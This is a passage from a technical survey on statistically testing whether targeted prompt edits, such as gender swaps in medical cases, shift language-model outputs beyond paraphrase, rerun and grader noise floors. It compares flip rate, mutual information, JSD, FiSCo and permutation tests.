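A paraphrase that changes the meaning can legitimately change the model's answer, so it raises the measured noise floor. Suppose that true paraphrases flip 6% of answers, but one paraphrase in ten changes the meaning and flips 40%. The measured floor is then 9.4%, and a targeted edit that flips 9% of answers appears to have no effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and conclude that a null result means only that the edit was indistinguishable from the paraphrases.

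Even their successful match is open to this criticism. Some readers would think a "fairly intense" ache is slightly worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and that difference could matter because the model had to decide how much care the patient needed.

#### How often people reject paraphrases

*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how often automatic paraphrases fail. Its framework, AUGMENT, prompts a language model to make one specified kind of change at a time, such as new prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, or a dialect. It then checks whether each paraphrase follows the instruction, keeps the meaning and sounds like something a real user would write. Dialect changes don't belong in a baseline for group bias, because a dialect can itself signal the speaker's group.

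Human annotators applied the same criteria to paraphrases of 120 short texts from BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on stereotypes. They accepted between 64% and 92%, depending on the kind of change and the model that wrote the paraphrase. For synonym changes, they accepted 84% of GPT-4o's paraphrases and 71% of DeepSeek-V3's. Just under half of the rejected synonym paraphrases had changed the meaning, or about 7% of all synonym paraphrases by GPT-4o and 13% of those by DeepSeek-V3. Most of the other rejected synonym paraphrases sounded unnatural.

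Automatic filters caught only some of these errors. Chataigner and colleagues tried several scores for similarity of meaning, along with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. No single threshold separated good paraphrases from bad ones across all types. BERTScore, a widely used similarity score, was high for almost all the paraphrases. The filters missed more bad paraphrases for synonyms and formal style than for the other types. This is a problem because synonyms are the obvious way to match a one-word edit.

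When no paraphrase of a text passed the filters, AUGMENT kept the original. Doing this in a noise-floor study would lower the floor, because unchanged prompts would count as paraphrases. The evaluator should remove such cases from both sides of the comparison and report how many it removed.

A language model that checks meaning can also be too lenient. Li and colleagues kept only paraphrases that an independent model had rated equivalent and that passed a similarity threshold. One author then read 240 of these and judged that 78 (32%) changed the robot's task. This author knew the study's hypotheses, so another reader might have reached a different figure. When the team repeated the analysis with only the approved paraphrases, each estimated effect of paraphrasing stayed within its original 95% interval. Many bad paraphrases may not change the conclusion, but evaluators have to label them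 to find out. They should have people who don't know the model's answers review at least a sample, and then calculate the floor with and without the rejected paraphrases.

#### The paraphrasing model's own style

Two models can follow the same paraphrasing instruction very differently. When Chataigner and colleagues asked for a change of prepositions, GPT-4o changed 6.7% of the text on average and DeepSeek-V3 changed 13.9%. When they asked for a change of voice, the figures were 14.1% and 25.8%. Matching the size of the edits removes this difference but leaves differences in tone. In the long paraphrase about sneezing, GPT-5.2 turned a casual message into formal prose that opens with a request for "guidance about a symptom". If a model takes patients more seriously when they write formally, the noise floor includes that effect too.

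An evaluator can test for this by having a second model write some of the paraphrases and comparing the noise floors of the two sets. The paraphrasing models should not be among the models under test, because a model might process its own phrasing more easily. Chataigner and colleagues kept paraphrasing and tested models separate for a similar reason.

### Why best and worst scores drift apart

A baseline should also use wordings that represent ordinary variation, since searching for the most harmful ones gives a very different number. Thakur and colleagues built BenchDrift, which rewords benchmark problems in 32 ways, from adding whitespace or politer phrasing to retelling a problem for an artist or a chef. A second language model, the validator, discards a rewording if someone who had never seen the original would arrive at a different answer. It would accept "half an hour" for "30 minutes"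 but reject "72 hours" for "8 days". On average, about 20 rewordings per problem remained.

Researchers tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, along with rewordings of each problem. The worst-case score counts a problem as correct only if the model solves the original and every rewording, and the best-case score counts it if the model solves any of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best. Across all models and benchmarks, the average gap between the best-case and worst-case scores was 74.7 percentage points.

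The gap between the best-case and worst-case scores can be large even if no wording is harder than another. Each added rewording gives the model another chance to fail and another to succeed, so the worst-case score can only fall or stay the same, and the best-case score can only rise or stay the same. Suppose a model had a 95% chance of solving any problem in any wording, independently each time. Its accuracy would be about 95% under every wording, but it would solve all 21 versions of a problem (the original and 20 rewordings) only 34% of the time, and at least one version almost always. These figures are close to Phi-4's, although real answers are not independent in this way, since some problems are easy in any wording.

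BenchDrift's results show the gap growing with the number of rewordings. With all rewordings, 67.2% of problems changed between correct and incorrect at least once. A single random rewording revealed 30% of these problems, five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%, or about 20%, 50% and 62% of all problems. A targeted edit is one change to the prompt, so it should be compared with a single-rewording figure like the 20%, because a floor based on ten rewordings would make almost any bias look harmless.

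The effect also depends on the type of rewording. Adding whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. The 32 types also include removing content and adding ambiguity, which are hard to call paraphrases even if the correct answer stays the same.

No human checked BenchDrift's validator or the model that graded the answers. When Thakur and colleagues used other models in these roles, the average share of problems that went from correct to incorrect fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%, although the ranking of the eight models hardly changed. They ran each wording only once at temperature 0 and didn't measure how often answers change when the same wording is rerun, so some of the changes may come from the serving system rather than the paraphrasing.

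They conclude that the strongest models' scores depend most on wording, since these models lose far more correct answers than they gain. This imbalance is partly because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points but can lose up to 93.4.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

A rigid scoring program may record a change when a model gives the same answer in a different form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates that varied the wording of the instructions and details such as whether letters or numbers labelled the options. They compared conventional scoring methods with a language model that read each response and judged whether it matched the correct answer.

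On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the templates under the conventional method, which compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. With the judge, it was 0.5 points. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of four open models also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical ranking. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a scoring program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. Automatic scoring can therefore work well if it allows for different forms of the same answer.

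The study's human annotations show that scoring doesn't explain all the variation between templates. For each benchmark, annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. For the remaining questions, annotators marked the model right with one template and wrong with another, so a scoring program didn't cause the difference.

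Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence of stability, and they are largely right about average accuracy. A bias audit, however, compares individual answers. The 27% of questions that changed did so across twelve templates, so two templates would disagree on fewer. But that figure doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, which an audit would record as flips.

Rerunning each prompt helps separate the effect of a paraphrase from ordinary variation between runs. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result in JSON. They ran an original prompt and three paraphrases of it three times each. Qwen2.5-7B returned valid JSON in 98.6% of its responses to the original prompt, but in only 31.2% of its responses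 to one of the paraphrases. It still chose the same category under both prompts for 94.1% of the items, so a program that accepted only valid JSON would have greatly exaggerated the model's sensitivity to paraphrasing.

Some sensitivity to wording remained after this correction. Qwen's category differed between the two prompts for 5.9% of the items, while three runs of the original prompt disagreed for only 2.3%. Changing the wording therefore more than doubled the disagreement, even though three runs have more chances to disagree than two. Agreement on categories was broadly similar for the other models except Olmo-3, whose category matched the original prompt's for only 20% to 35% of the items. Olmo-3 was just as unstable on reruns, where all three runs agreed for 34% of the items. Random guessing among four categories would give 25% agreement, so many of Olmo-3's responses probably contained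 no recognisable category.

Scoring explains much of the variation in reported benchmark scores, but a smaller paraphrase floor remains when people or more flexible programs read the answers. An evaluator should count unreadable responses separately from changed answers and score the targeted edits and the paraphrases in the same way. Yang and colleagues base some of their measures on the probabilities of the answer options, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. However, Yang and colleagues' paraphrases change the wording of the patient's description rather than the answer format, so scoring errors should affect both sides of their comparison about equally.

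## Choosing a measure of how much outputs changed

After collecting outputs for the original, edited and paraphrased prompts, an evaluator needs a measure of how much the outputs differ. Suppose a targeted edit lowers a model's probability of answering "yes" from 95% to 85%. The most likely answer is still "yes", so comparing the most likely answers shows no change, even though the model would now answer "no" three times as often.

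### Measures that compare answers

The flip rate is the easiest measure to explain, but it treats a move from 51% to 49% "yes" the same as a move from 99% to 1%. It also depends on how the evaluator gets the answers. At temperature 0, the shift from 95% to 85% produces no flip. With one sampled answer per prompt, the answers to the original and changed prompts would differ 18.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for two runs of the original prompt. Sampling can reveal the shift, but only over many cases.

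Mutual information and the phi coefficient measure how closely the answers before and after the edit are associated. Both start from a two-by-two table. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of cases with answer $a$ before the edit and $b$ after it, where 1 means yes and 0 means no, and let $p_{a\cdot}$ and $p_{\cdot b}$ be the row and column totals. Then

$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_{a,b} p_{ab}\log_2\frac{p_{ab}}{p_{a\cdot}\,p_{\cdot b}} \qquad\qquad \phi = \frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}-p_{10}\,p_{01}}{\sqrt{p_{1\cdot}\,p_{0\cdot}\,p_{\cdot 1}\,p_{\cdot 0}}}$$

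Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the first answer reduces uncertainty about the second. MedPerturb used it to measure the effects of its edits, with a higher value meaning more stable answers. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 1 if no answer changes, 0 if the two sets of answers are unrelated and −1 if every answer reverses. Mutual information can't distinguish no change from a complete reversal, because the first answer predicts the second perfectly in both cases.

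Suppose a model answers yes to half of 100 cases and an edit flips five answers in each direction. Phi is 0.80 and mutual information is 0.53 bits. If all ten flips go from yes to no, phi is 0.82 and mutual information is 0.61 bits. Both measures are slightly higher, which suggests more stability, even though the second edit consistently works against the patients.

Both measures also become unreliable when nearly all answers are the same. If a model answers yes to every case before and after the edit, mutual information is zero, as it would be for unrelated answers, and phi is undefined because its denominator is zero. The 8B Llama model, for example, almost always answered yes to the MedPerturb question about tests and referrals. When Yang and colleagues removed the gender markers, the model changed its answer for one fewer patient than it did after the paraphrase. That one patient changed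 phi by 1.00, which is the difference between no association and perfect agreement.

### Measures that compare probabilities

If the model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can compare them directly. Let $P$ be the probabilities of the answers to one case before the edit and $Q$ the probabilities after it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

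where $k$ runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the move from 95% to 85%, it is 0.073 bits, but for the reverse move it is 0.101 bits, so the result depends on which prompt the evaluator treats as the original. It also has no upper limit. If an answer had some probability before the edit and has none afterwards, the divergence is infinite, and a few cases close to this extreme can dominate an average.

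The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

In the example, the average distribution is 90% "yes" and 10% "no". The original distribution diverges from it by 0.024 bits and the edited one by 0.018 bits, so the JSD, which is the mean of the two, is 0.021 bits. The JSD would be 1 bit if the probability of "yes" fell from 100% to 0%. If it fell from 51% to 49%, the JSD would be only 0.0003 bits, although the most likely answer would change from "yes" to "no".

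The JSD is hard to interpret on its own. A mean of 0.1 over 100 cases could come from ten complete reversals and 90 unchanged cases, or from a drop from 95% to 67% "yes" in every case, without changing the most likely answer in any of them. Reporting the flip rate as well helps distinguish these situations. The JSD also doesn't show direction, since it is the same for a fall from 95% to 85% as for a rise from 85% to 95%. The change in log-odds does show direction. When the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.73.

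### How often the measures detect an effect

To compare the power of the five measures, Yang and colleagues simulated edits with known effects. They started from the log-odds that the 8B and 70B Llama models had produced for the original MedPerturb descriptions, which gave six combinations of model and question with 100 patients each. They simulated a paraphrase by adding normally distributed noise to each patient's log-odds. They simulated a targeted edit by adding noise of the same size plus a second random shift, which represented the edit's own effect. They varied the sizes of the noise and the shift, and ran 1,000 simulations for every setting.

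The team calculated KL and JSD from the resulting probabilities. For the other three measures, they drew a yes-or-no answer at random from each probability. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, KL and JSD detected almost every effect on the 8B model's decisions about whether patients needed a visit. Flip rate, mutual information and phi detected the same effects hardly more often than the 5% expected by chance. On the question that the 8B model had answered yes for 99 of 100 patients, mutual information and phi detected nothing, however large the effect, while KL and JSD still detected effects. Detecting an effect in the 70B model required larger shifts, because its answers were closer to certain.

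When the simulated edit had no effect of its own, the tests' false positive rate averaged 4.3%, close to the intended 5%, and no test's rate exceeded 7.5%. The average includes tests that never produced a positive result, which lowers it slightly.

The simulation supports using KL or JSD when probabilities are available, but part of their advantage comes from receiving exact probabilities, while the other three measures received a single random answer from each distribution. An evaluator who can only sample answers shouldn't expect the same power from JSD. The simulated effects also had no overall direction, so the results don't show how well the measures detect an edit that shifts the answers for every patient in the same direction.

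High power can also make a very small effect statistically significant. In Yang and colleagues' test on occupational biographies, for example, a gender swap raised the larger model's mean JSD only 0.005 above the paraphrase baseline.

### When probabilities are unavailable

Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested models from nine providers, and most did not expose them. Even with an open model, the probability of the next token means little if the answer is long. If the model reasons first, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning in that run.

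The evaluator can instead run each prompt several times and use the frequencies of the answers as estimates of their probabilities. If a model says yes in nine of ten runs before the edit and seven of ten after it, the evaluator calculates the JSD between the distributions with 90% and 70% yes answers. KL is unsuitable here because it is infinite when an answer appears once in the first ten runs and never in the second ten.

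JSD estimates from few runs are too high on average. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, two sets of ten answers to the same prompt have an average JSD of about 0.04 bits, twice the true divergence in the example of 95% and 85%. With 100 answers in each set, the average is about 0.004 bits. An evaluator therefore has to compare the sampled JSD with the JSD between reruns of the unchanged prompt, using the same number of runs.

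Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt on MedPerturb. On the question about managing at home, swapping the patient's gender produced almost the same mean Jensen-Shannon divergence in the 8B and 70B models (0.019 and 0.020). But the rerun floor, which is the divergence from repeatedly sampling the unchanged prompt, was less than half as high in the 70B model as in the 8B model. The effect of the gender swap therefore exceeded the floor only in the 70B model.

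Small samples can also miss a change completely. For every question and edit, the 70B model gave the same answer in all 20 runs (ten before the edit and ten after) for at least 73 of the 100 patients, so these patients add nothing to the measured divergence. If the true probability of "yes" fell from 99% to 95%, ten runs of each prompt would still produce 20 yes answers more than half the time.

### Long answers

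Free text has no fixed set of answers to count. If the text contains a decision, such as whether to see a doctor, the evaluator can extract the decision and compute its flip rate. This measure does not capture changes in the rest of the text, including how urgent the advice sounds and which treatments it mentions.

Embedding distance compares the whole text. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. A common distance between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

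$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Comparing the vectors takes little compute, but they reflect topic, tone and length as well as the advice. A small difference in wording can also carry an important difference in meaning. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two pairs of sentences as examples. The sentences in the first pair use different words to express the same idea, that artificial intelligence is spreading through many industries. In the second pair, a female software engineer plans a master's degree in computer science and a male mechanical engineer plans one in engineering management.

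SimCSE, an embedding method, gave the first pair a similarity of 0.64 and the second pair 0.84. BERTScore also rated the second pair as more similar (0.95 against 0.89), as did a simple comparison of word counts (0.50 against 0.06). All three methods therefore ranked the pairs in the wrong order. Xu and colleagues selected these pairs as illustrations, so the results show that the error can happen but not how often it does.

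#### Comparing claims with FiSCo

Xu and colleagues developed FiSCo (Fine-grained Semantic Comparison) to compare what responses claim. The evaluator writes two groups of prompts that differ only in a detail such as the person's name, for example ten with male names and ten with female names, and collects the responses. One language model then splits each response into separate claims. For each pair of responses, a checker model compares every claim in one response with the whole of the other response, in both directions. It labels the claim as entailed (supported), contradicted or neutral, meaning neither. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did both jobs. The similarity of the two responses is

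$$S = \frac{\alpha C_E + \beta C_N + \gamma C_C}{C_E + C_N + C_C}$$

where $C_E$, $C_N$ and $C_C$ are the numbers of entailed, neutral and contradicted claims, and the Greek letters are weights. By default, $\alpha$ is 1 and the other two are 0, so $S$ is the share of claims that the other response supports.

FiSCo then tests whether responses from different groups are less similar than responses from the same group. The similarity within groups serves as the noise floor. FiSCo correctly rated the first pair of sentences above as more similar (0.89) than the second (0.27). But the two engineers also had different occupations, so the low score doesn't come only from the difference in degrees.

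The score can also fall because one response is longer than the other. Suppose one response makes five claims, and another makes the same five and adds five more. Ten of the 15 claims have support in the other response, so $S$ is 0.67 although the responses don't disagree. If a model tends to write longer answers for one group, the two groups' responses will score as less similar. The extra claims lower $S$ by the same amount whether they are useful advice that the other group didn't get or just padding.

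Setting the weight for neutral claims to 1 would raise $S$ to 1 in this example, but it would also hide real omissions. Xu and colleagues found that results became unstable as this weight approached 1, because most differences between responses were neutral claims rather than contradictions. They advise keeping it below 0.8, but they also suggest a weight of 1 for moderate-stakes uses such as rewriting text in a different tone.

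#### How well FiSCo worked

Xu and colleagues first asked people which of two responses was closer in meaning to a third. FiSCo's score matched their choices 80% of the time, compared with 77% for SimCSE, the best of the other methods. The human labels were uncertain, since agreement between annotators was 0.395 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

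A second experiment tested the whole procedure. For each question, GPT-4o wrote three sets of ten responses, two for the same persona and one for a different persona. FiSCo detected the difference between personas in about 75% of comparisons, but it also reported a difference between the two sets for the same persona in 33% to 37% of comparisons, which were false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 70%, compared with 67% for BLEU, a measure of word overlap. For gender, BLEU produced fewer false alarms than FiSCo (23% against 37%).

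The significance threshold should have limited false alarms to about 5%. One likely reason for the excess is that FiSCo treats the similarity scores as independent, although each response appears in many pairs. The different personas were also an easy test of sensitivity. In one example, the woman was a recent graduate and the man had more than ten years of work experience, so good advice should differ between them.

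Xu and colleagues then applied FiSCo to nine models and found significant differences in 5% to 37% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts varied age, gender or race. Of these 27 rates, only Mistral 7B's 37% for race was above the false alarm rate for the same attribute in the second experiment. The false alarm rate may have differed here, because these models ran at temperature 0. Still, the results are weak evidence of bias without a control that compares two groups with the same attribute.

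FiSCo's scores also depend on which model is used as the checker. When Xu and colleagues replaced the Llama checker with three other models on 400 pairs of responses, the rank correlations with the original scores were only 0.50 to 0.57. Two evaluators using different checkers could therefore disagree about which pairs of responses are most alike.

### Measuring the grader's noise

An automated grader, such as a checker model, can give different verdicts on the same text. Suppose a grader gives its usual verdict 95% of the time and the opposite verdict 5%. Two gradings of the same output then differ 9.5% of the time, and an audit would count these differences as flips even if the tested model never changed its answer.

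To measure the grader's noise, the evaluator saves a set of outputs and has the grader score each one several times with the same instructions. Each grading needs a separate call with caching turned off, or the service may return the earlier verdict. Any disagreement between these gradings comes from the grader. If new runs of the tested model produce 12% disagreement after grading, and regrading saved outputs produces 9.5%, most of the noise floor comes from the grader. The evaluator can reduce the grader's noise without changing the tested model by taking a majority vote over several gradings.

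Raw agreement can make a grader look better than it is. If a grader passes 95% of outputs, two unrelated sets of verdicts with that pass rate would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. An observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of −0.05. Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, also works for more than two sets of verdicts and for ordered scales. These coefficients show whether a grader consistently distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. To compare with a flip rate, the evaluator needs the raw disagreement, because that is what adds to the flips.

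In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models grade identical outputs three times each. When the models judged whether summaries were faithful to their source, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they chose the better of two conversations, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

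Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that turning off sampling lowered the judges' accuracy on the summaries by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. These drops were no larger than the typical variation between runs, so they are weak evidence against using temperature 0. A majority vote of three gradings raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

Newer results at temperature 0 show much less noise. Norman and colleagues had 16 models regrade the same pairs of responses three to five times. The average alpha was 0.943 on MT-Bench, the same conversation benchmark, and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. The two studies used different models as well as different temperatures, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

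A consistent grader can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it favoured one of the two positions in about 69% of comparisons. If an evaluator always put the response for the male patient first, this preference could look like a gender effect. Norman and colleagues recommend grading every pair in both orders. They found almost no preference for longer responses in any of their 21 judges, but tested this with only one set of instructions.

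For numerical scores, the typical size of the differences between gradings is more informative than the share of exact matches. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses exact consistency, the share of responses that receive the same score from 0 to 100 in all three gradings, so scores of 84, 85 and 85 count as inconsistent. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, instead reports the uncertainty of average scores. GPT-4o mini graded 200 outputs per task ten times, and the resulting 95% intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

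### Matching the measure to the output

| Output | Access to the model | Measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no or multiple choice | Answer probabilities | JSD per case, reported with the flip rate | A tiny effect can be statistically significant |
| Yes-or-no or multiple choice | Text only, with repeated runs | JSD between answer frequencies | Few runs inflate the estimate and miss rare answers |
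| Yes-or-no or multiple choice | Text only, one run per prompt | Flip rate | Low power |
| Long text that contains a decision | Text only | Flip rate of the extracted decision | Grader noise, and loss of the remaining content |
| Long text whose full content matters | Text only | Claim-level entailment, within and between groups | Length differences, false alarms and the choice of checker |
| Long text, for a quick first check | Text only | Embedding distance, within and between groups | Style can outweigh substance |
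| Numerical score from a grader | Text only | Difference in scores, averaged over several gradings | Consistent grader bias remains |

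## Testing whether a shift exceeds the floor

A targeted edit rarely changes outputs by exactly as much as a paraphrase does, so the evaluator needs a test to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. An unsigned test compares how much the outputs changed, regardless of direction. A signed test checks whether they moved consistently in one direction, such as towards admitting a patient. When answers are yes or no, a signed test can easily detect a small effect that hardly changes the flip rate.

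### Comparing the edit with paraphrases

Suppose the evaluator has calculated two divergences for each case, one between the original prompt and the targeted edit and one between the original prompt and its paraphrase. Subtracting them gives one number per case:

$$\Delta_i = d(x_i, x_i^{\text{edit}}) - d(x_i, x_i^{\text{para}})$$

Here $d$ is the JSD or KL divergence between the model's answers to the two prompts. A paired t-test divides the average of these differences by its standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. With many cases, a ratio above about 1.65 is significant at the 5% level if the evaluator tests only for changes larger than the baseline.

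In the MedQA experiment, Yang and colleagues found a mean JSD of 0.101 after the gender swap and 0.096 after the paraphrase for the 8B model. For the 70B model, the means were 0.041 and 0.032. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 0.009 and 0.004 for these differences, so the gender swap's mean exceeded the paraphrase's by 0.6 standard errors for the 8B model and 2.1 for the 70B model.

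The t-test assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. Divergences are usually skewed, with most cases near zero and a few very large, but this matters little with hundreds of cases. With only a few dozen, the evaluator can instead swap the labels "edit" and "paraphrase" at random within each case, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

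Mutual information and phi each give a single number for the whole dataset, so there are no case-by-case differences to average. For these measures and the flip rate, Yang and colleagues bootstrapped over cases, keeping the original, edited and paraphrased versions of each case together. In each resample, they calculated the measure for the edit and for the paraphrase and subtracted one from the other. Resampling cases separately for the edit and the paraphrase would lose the pairing and make the result less precise.

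For the flip rate, the p-value is the share of resamples in which the edit flips no more answers than the paraphrase. Higher mutual information and phi mean more stable answers, so for these two metrics the p-value is the share of resamples in which the edit scores at least as high as the paraphrase. On MedPerturb, the expressive language edit flipped the 8B model's answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. This excess disappeared in one resample in 1,000 (p = 0.001).

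Both tests treat the wordings as fixed. If each case has only one paraphrase, the result describes the average difference between the specific edits and paraphrases used, and another set of paraphrases could give a different result.

### Comparing the edit with reruns

A permutation test compares the edit with the rerun floor. If the edit has no effect, it doesn't matter which answers came from the original prompt and which from the edited one. For each MedPerturb description and question, Yang and colleagues pooled ten answers to each prompt, shuffled the 20 answers and split them into two new groups of ten. They then recalculated the mean JSD over all 100 patients. After $B$ = 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is

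$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a mean JSD at least as large as the real one}}{1 + B}$$

Adding one to both numbers counts the real arrangement as one of the possible ones, so the p-value can never be zero. The shuffling has to stay within each case because the model is more likely to answer yes for some patients than for others.

The edits that added uncertain or expressive language caused shifts larger than the rerun floor on all three questions in both models, but removing the gender markers never did.

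#### How many paraphrases a single case needs

An evaluator with several paraphrases of the same case can test that case on its own by ranking the change caused by the edit among the changes caused by the paraphrases. If the edit affects the model no differently from another paraphrase, its change is equally likely to take any position in the ranking. The p-value is (1 + the number of paraphrases that changed the output at least as much as the edit) / (1 + the total number of paraphrases).

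With four paraphrases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, or 0.20, even if the edit changes the output far more than any of them. The evaluator needs at least 19 paraphrases for a single case to reach 1/20, or 0.05. With 19, about five cases in 100 would still reach that level by chance.

Combining the ranks from many cases usually makes more sense. If each case has four paraphrases and the edit has no special effect, the edit should rank first in about 20 of 100 cases. The probability that it ranks first in 30 or more is only about 1%. The test works best with a graded measure such as the JSD, because flips would leave most ranks tied.

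### Testing whole answers

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a permutation test for free text. The evaluator collects the same number of answers to the original prompt and the changed one, then calculates the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of answers to the original prompt. These similarities show how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The evaluator also calculates the similarity between every answer to the original prompt and every answer to the changed one. The test statistic is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two sets of similarities.

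To get a p-value, the software repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two prompts and recalculates the statistic each time. It shuffles whole answers rather than similarity scores because each answer appears in many pairs, so the scores are not independent.

Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a healthcare question, adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four others (a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for a machine learning conference) to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, no medical role had a significant effect, while the other roles had one in five of eight cases.

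They conclude that smaller models respond less predictably to roles. This fits Gemma-2-9B, which changed significantly for three medical roles and none of the others. But Llama-3.1-8B followed the expected pattern as closely as GPT-3.5 did, with three significant results among the non-medical roles and none among the medical ones.

The p-values also depended heavily on the embedding model. With OpenAI's ada-002, no medical role had a significant effect. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other embedding models, all eight roles had significant effects. The effect sizes were more informative, since these three models gave 0.02 to 0.09 for the medical roles and 0.35 to 0.48 for the child. An evaluator who reports only significance could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the medical roles by switching embedding models, even if the tested model stays the same.

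The choice of statistic also mattered. In another comparison, the JSD was significant for two of the eight roles, while a different distance between the two sets of answers was significant for all eight. Evaluators should choose the embedding model and the statistic before they see the results.

The test compares the changed prompt with reruns of the original, so a significant result could come from the meaning of an added instruction or just from the extra words. Control edits can help distinguish the two. In a second experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked for advice about preventing heart disease. They compared how often the test was significant after changes that should alter the advice, such as a different cholesterol level, and after irrelevant ones, such as a new name.

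### Why a small effect hardly changes the flip rate

For yes-or-no answers, Bellibatlu and colleagues show exactly how an effect changes the flip rate. Suppose the model says yes with probability $p_0$ under the original prompt and $p_1$ under the edited one, and each prompt runs once. The answers differ if the model says yes and then no, or no and then yes, so the expected flip rate is

$$d = p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0) = p_0 + p_1 - 2p_0p_1$$

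The rerun floors of the two prompts are $f_0 = 2p_0(1-p_0)$ and $f_1 = 2p_1(1-p_1)$, and their average is $p_0 + p_1 - p_0^2 - p_1^2$. Subtracting this average from $d$ leaves $p_0^2 + p_1^2 - 2p_0p_1$, which is $(p_1-p_0)^2$. Therefore

$$d = \frac{f_0+f_1}{2} + (p_1-p_0)^2$$

The expected flip rate is the average of the two floors plus the square of the shift in probability. With more than two possible answers, the squared shift is replaced by half the sum of the squared changes in the answers' probabilities. Over many cases, the flip rate exceeds the average floor by the average of the squared shifts.

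Suppose an edit raises the probability of "yes" from 0.30 to 0.40. The floor is 0.42 before the edit and 0.48 after it, and the expected flip rate between the two versions is 0.46. A shift of ten percentage points, which could matter a great deal to patients, puts the flip rate only one percentage point above the average floor of 0.45. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a flip rate within the floor is no evidence that a model is fair.

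The average must include the floor under the edited prompt. Suppose the edit raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.80. The floor is 0.42 under the original prompt and 0.32 under the edited one, and the flip rate is 0.38. The flip rate is one percentage point above the average of the two floors but four points below the floor of the original prompt. An evaluator who had rerun only the original prompt would find fewer flips than expected, even though the edit had a real effect, because the edit makes the model's outputs more consistent.

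The same problem can affect a comparison with paraphrases. If the paraphrase leaves the probability at 0.70, it flips 42% of answers while the edit flips 38%. The paraphrase would seem to have the larger effect, even though only the edit changed the probability. Comparing exact probabilities avoids this, since the JSD would be zero for the paraphrase and positive for the edit.

### Testing the direction

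A signed test uses information that the flip rate discards. Imagine 1,000 cases in which the edit raises the probability of "yes" from 0.30 to 0.40. The model answers each prompt once, and on average the answers divide as follows:

| | Edited prompt: yes | Edited prompt: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Original prompt: yes** | 120 | 180 |
| **Original prompt: no** | 280 | 420 |

The 460 cases with different answers are discordant pairs. If the edit had no effect on any case, each discordant pair would be equally likely to differ in either direction. Under this assumption, the exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

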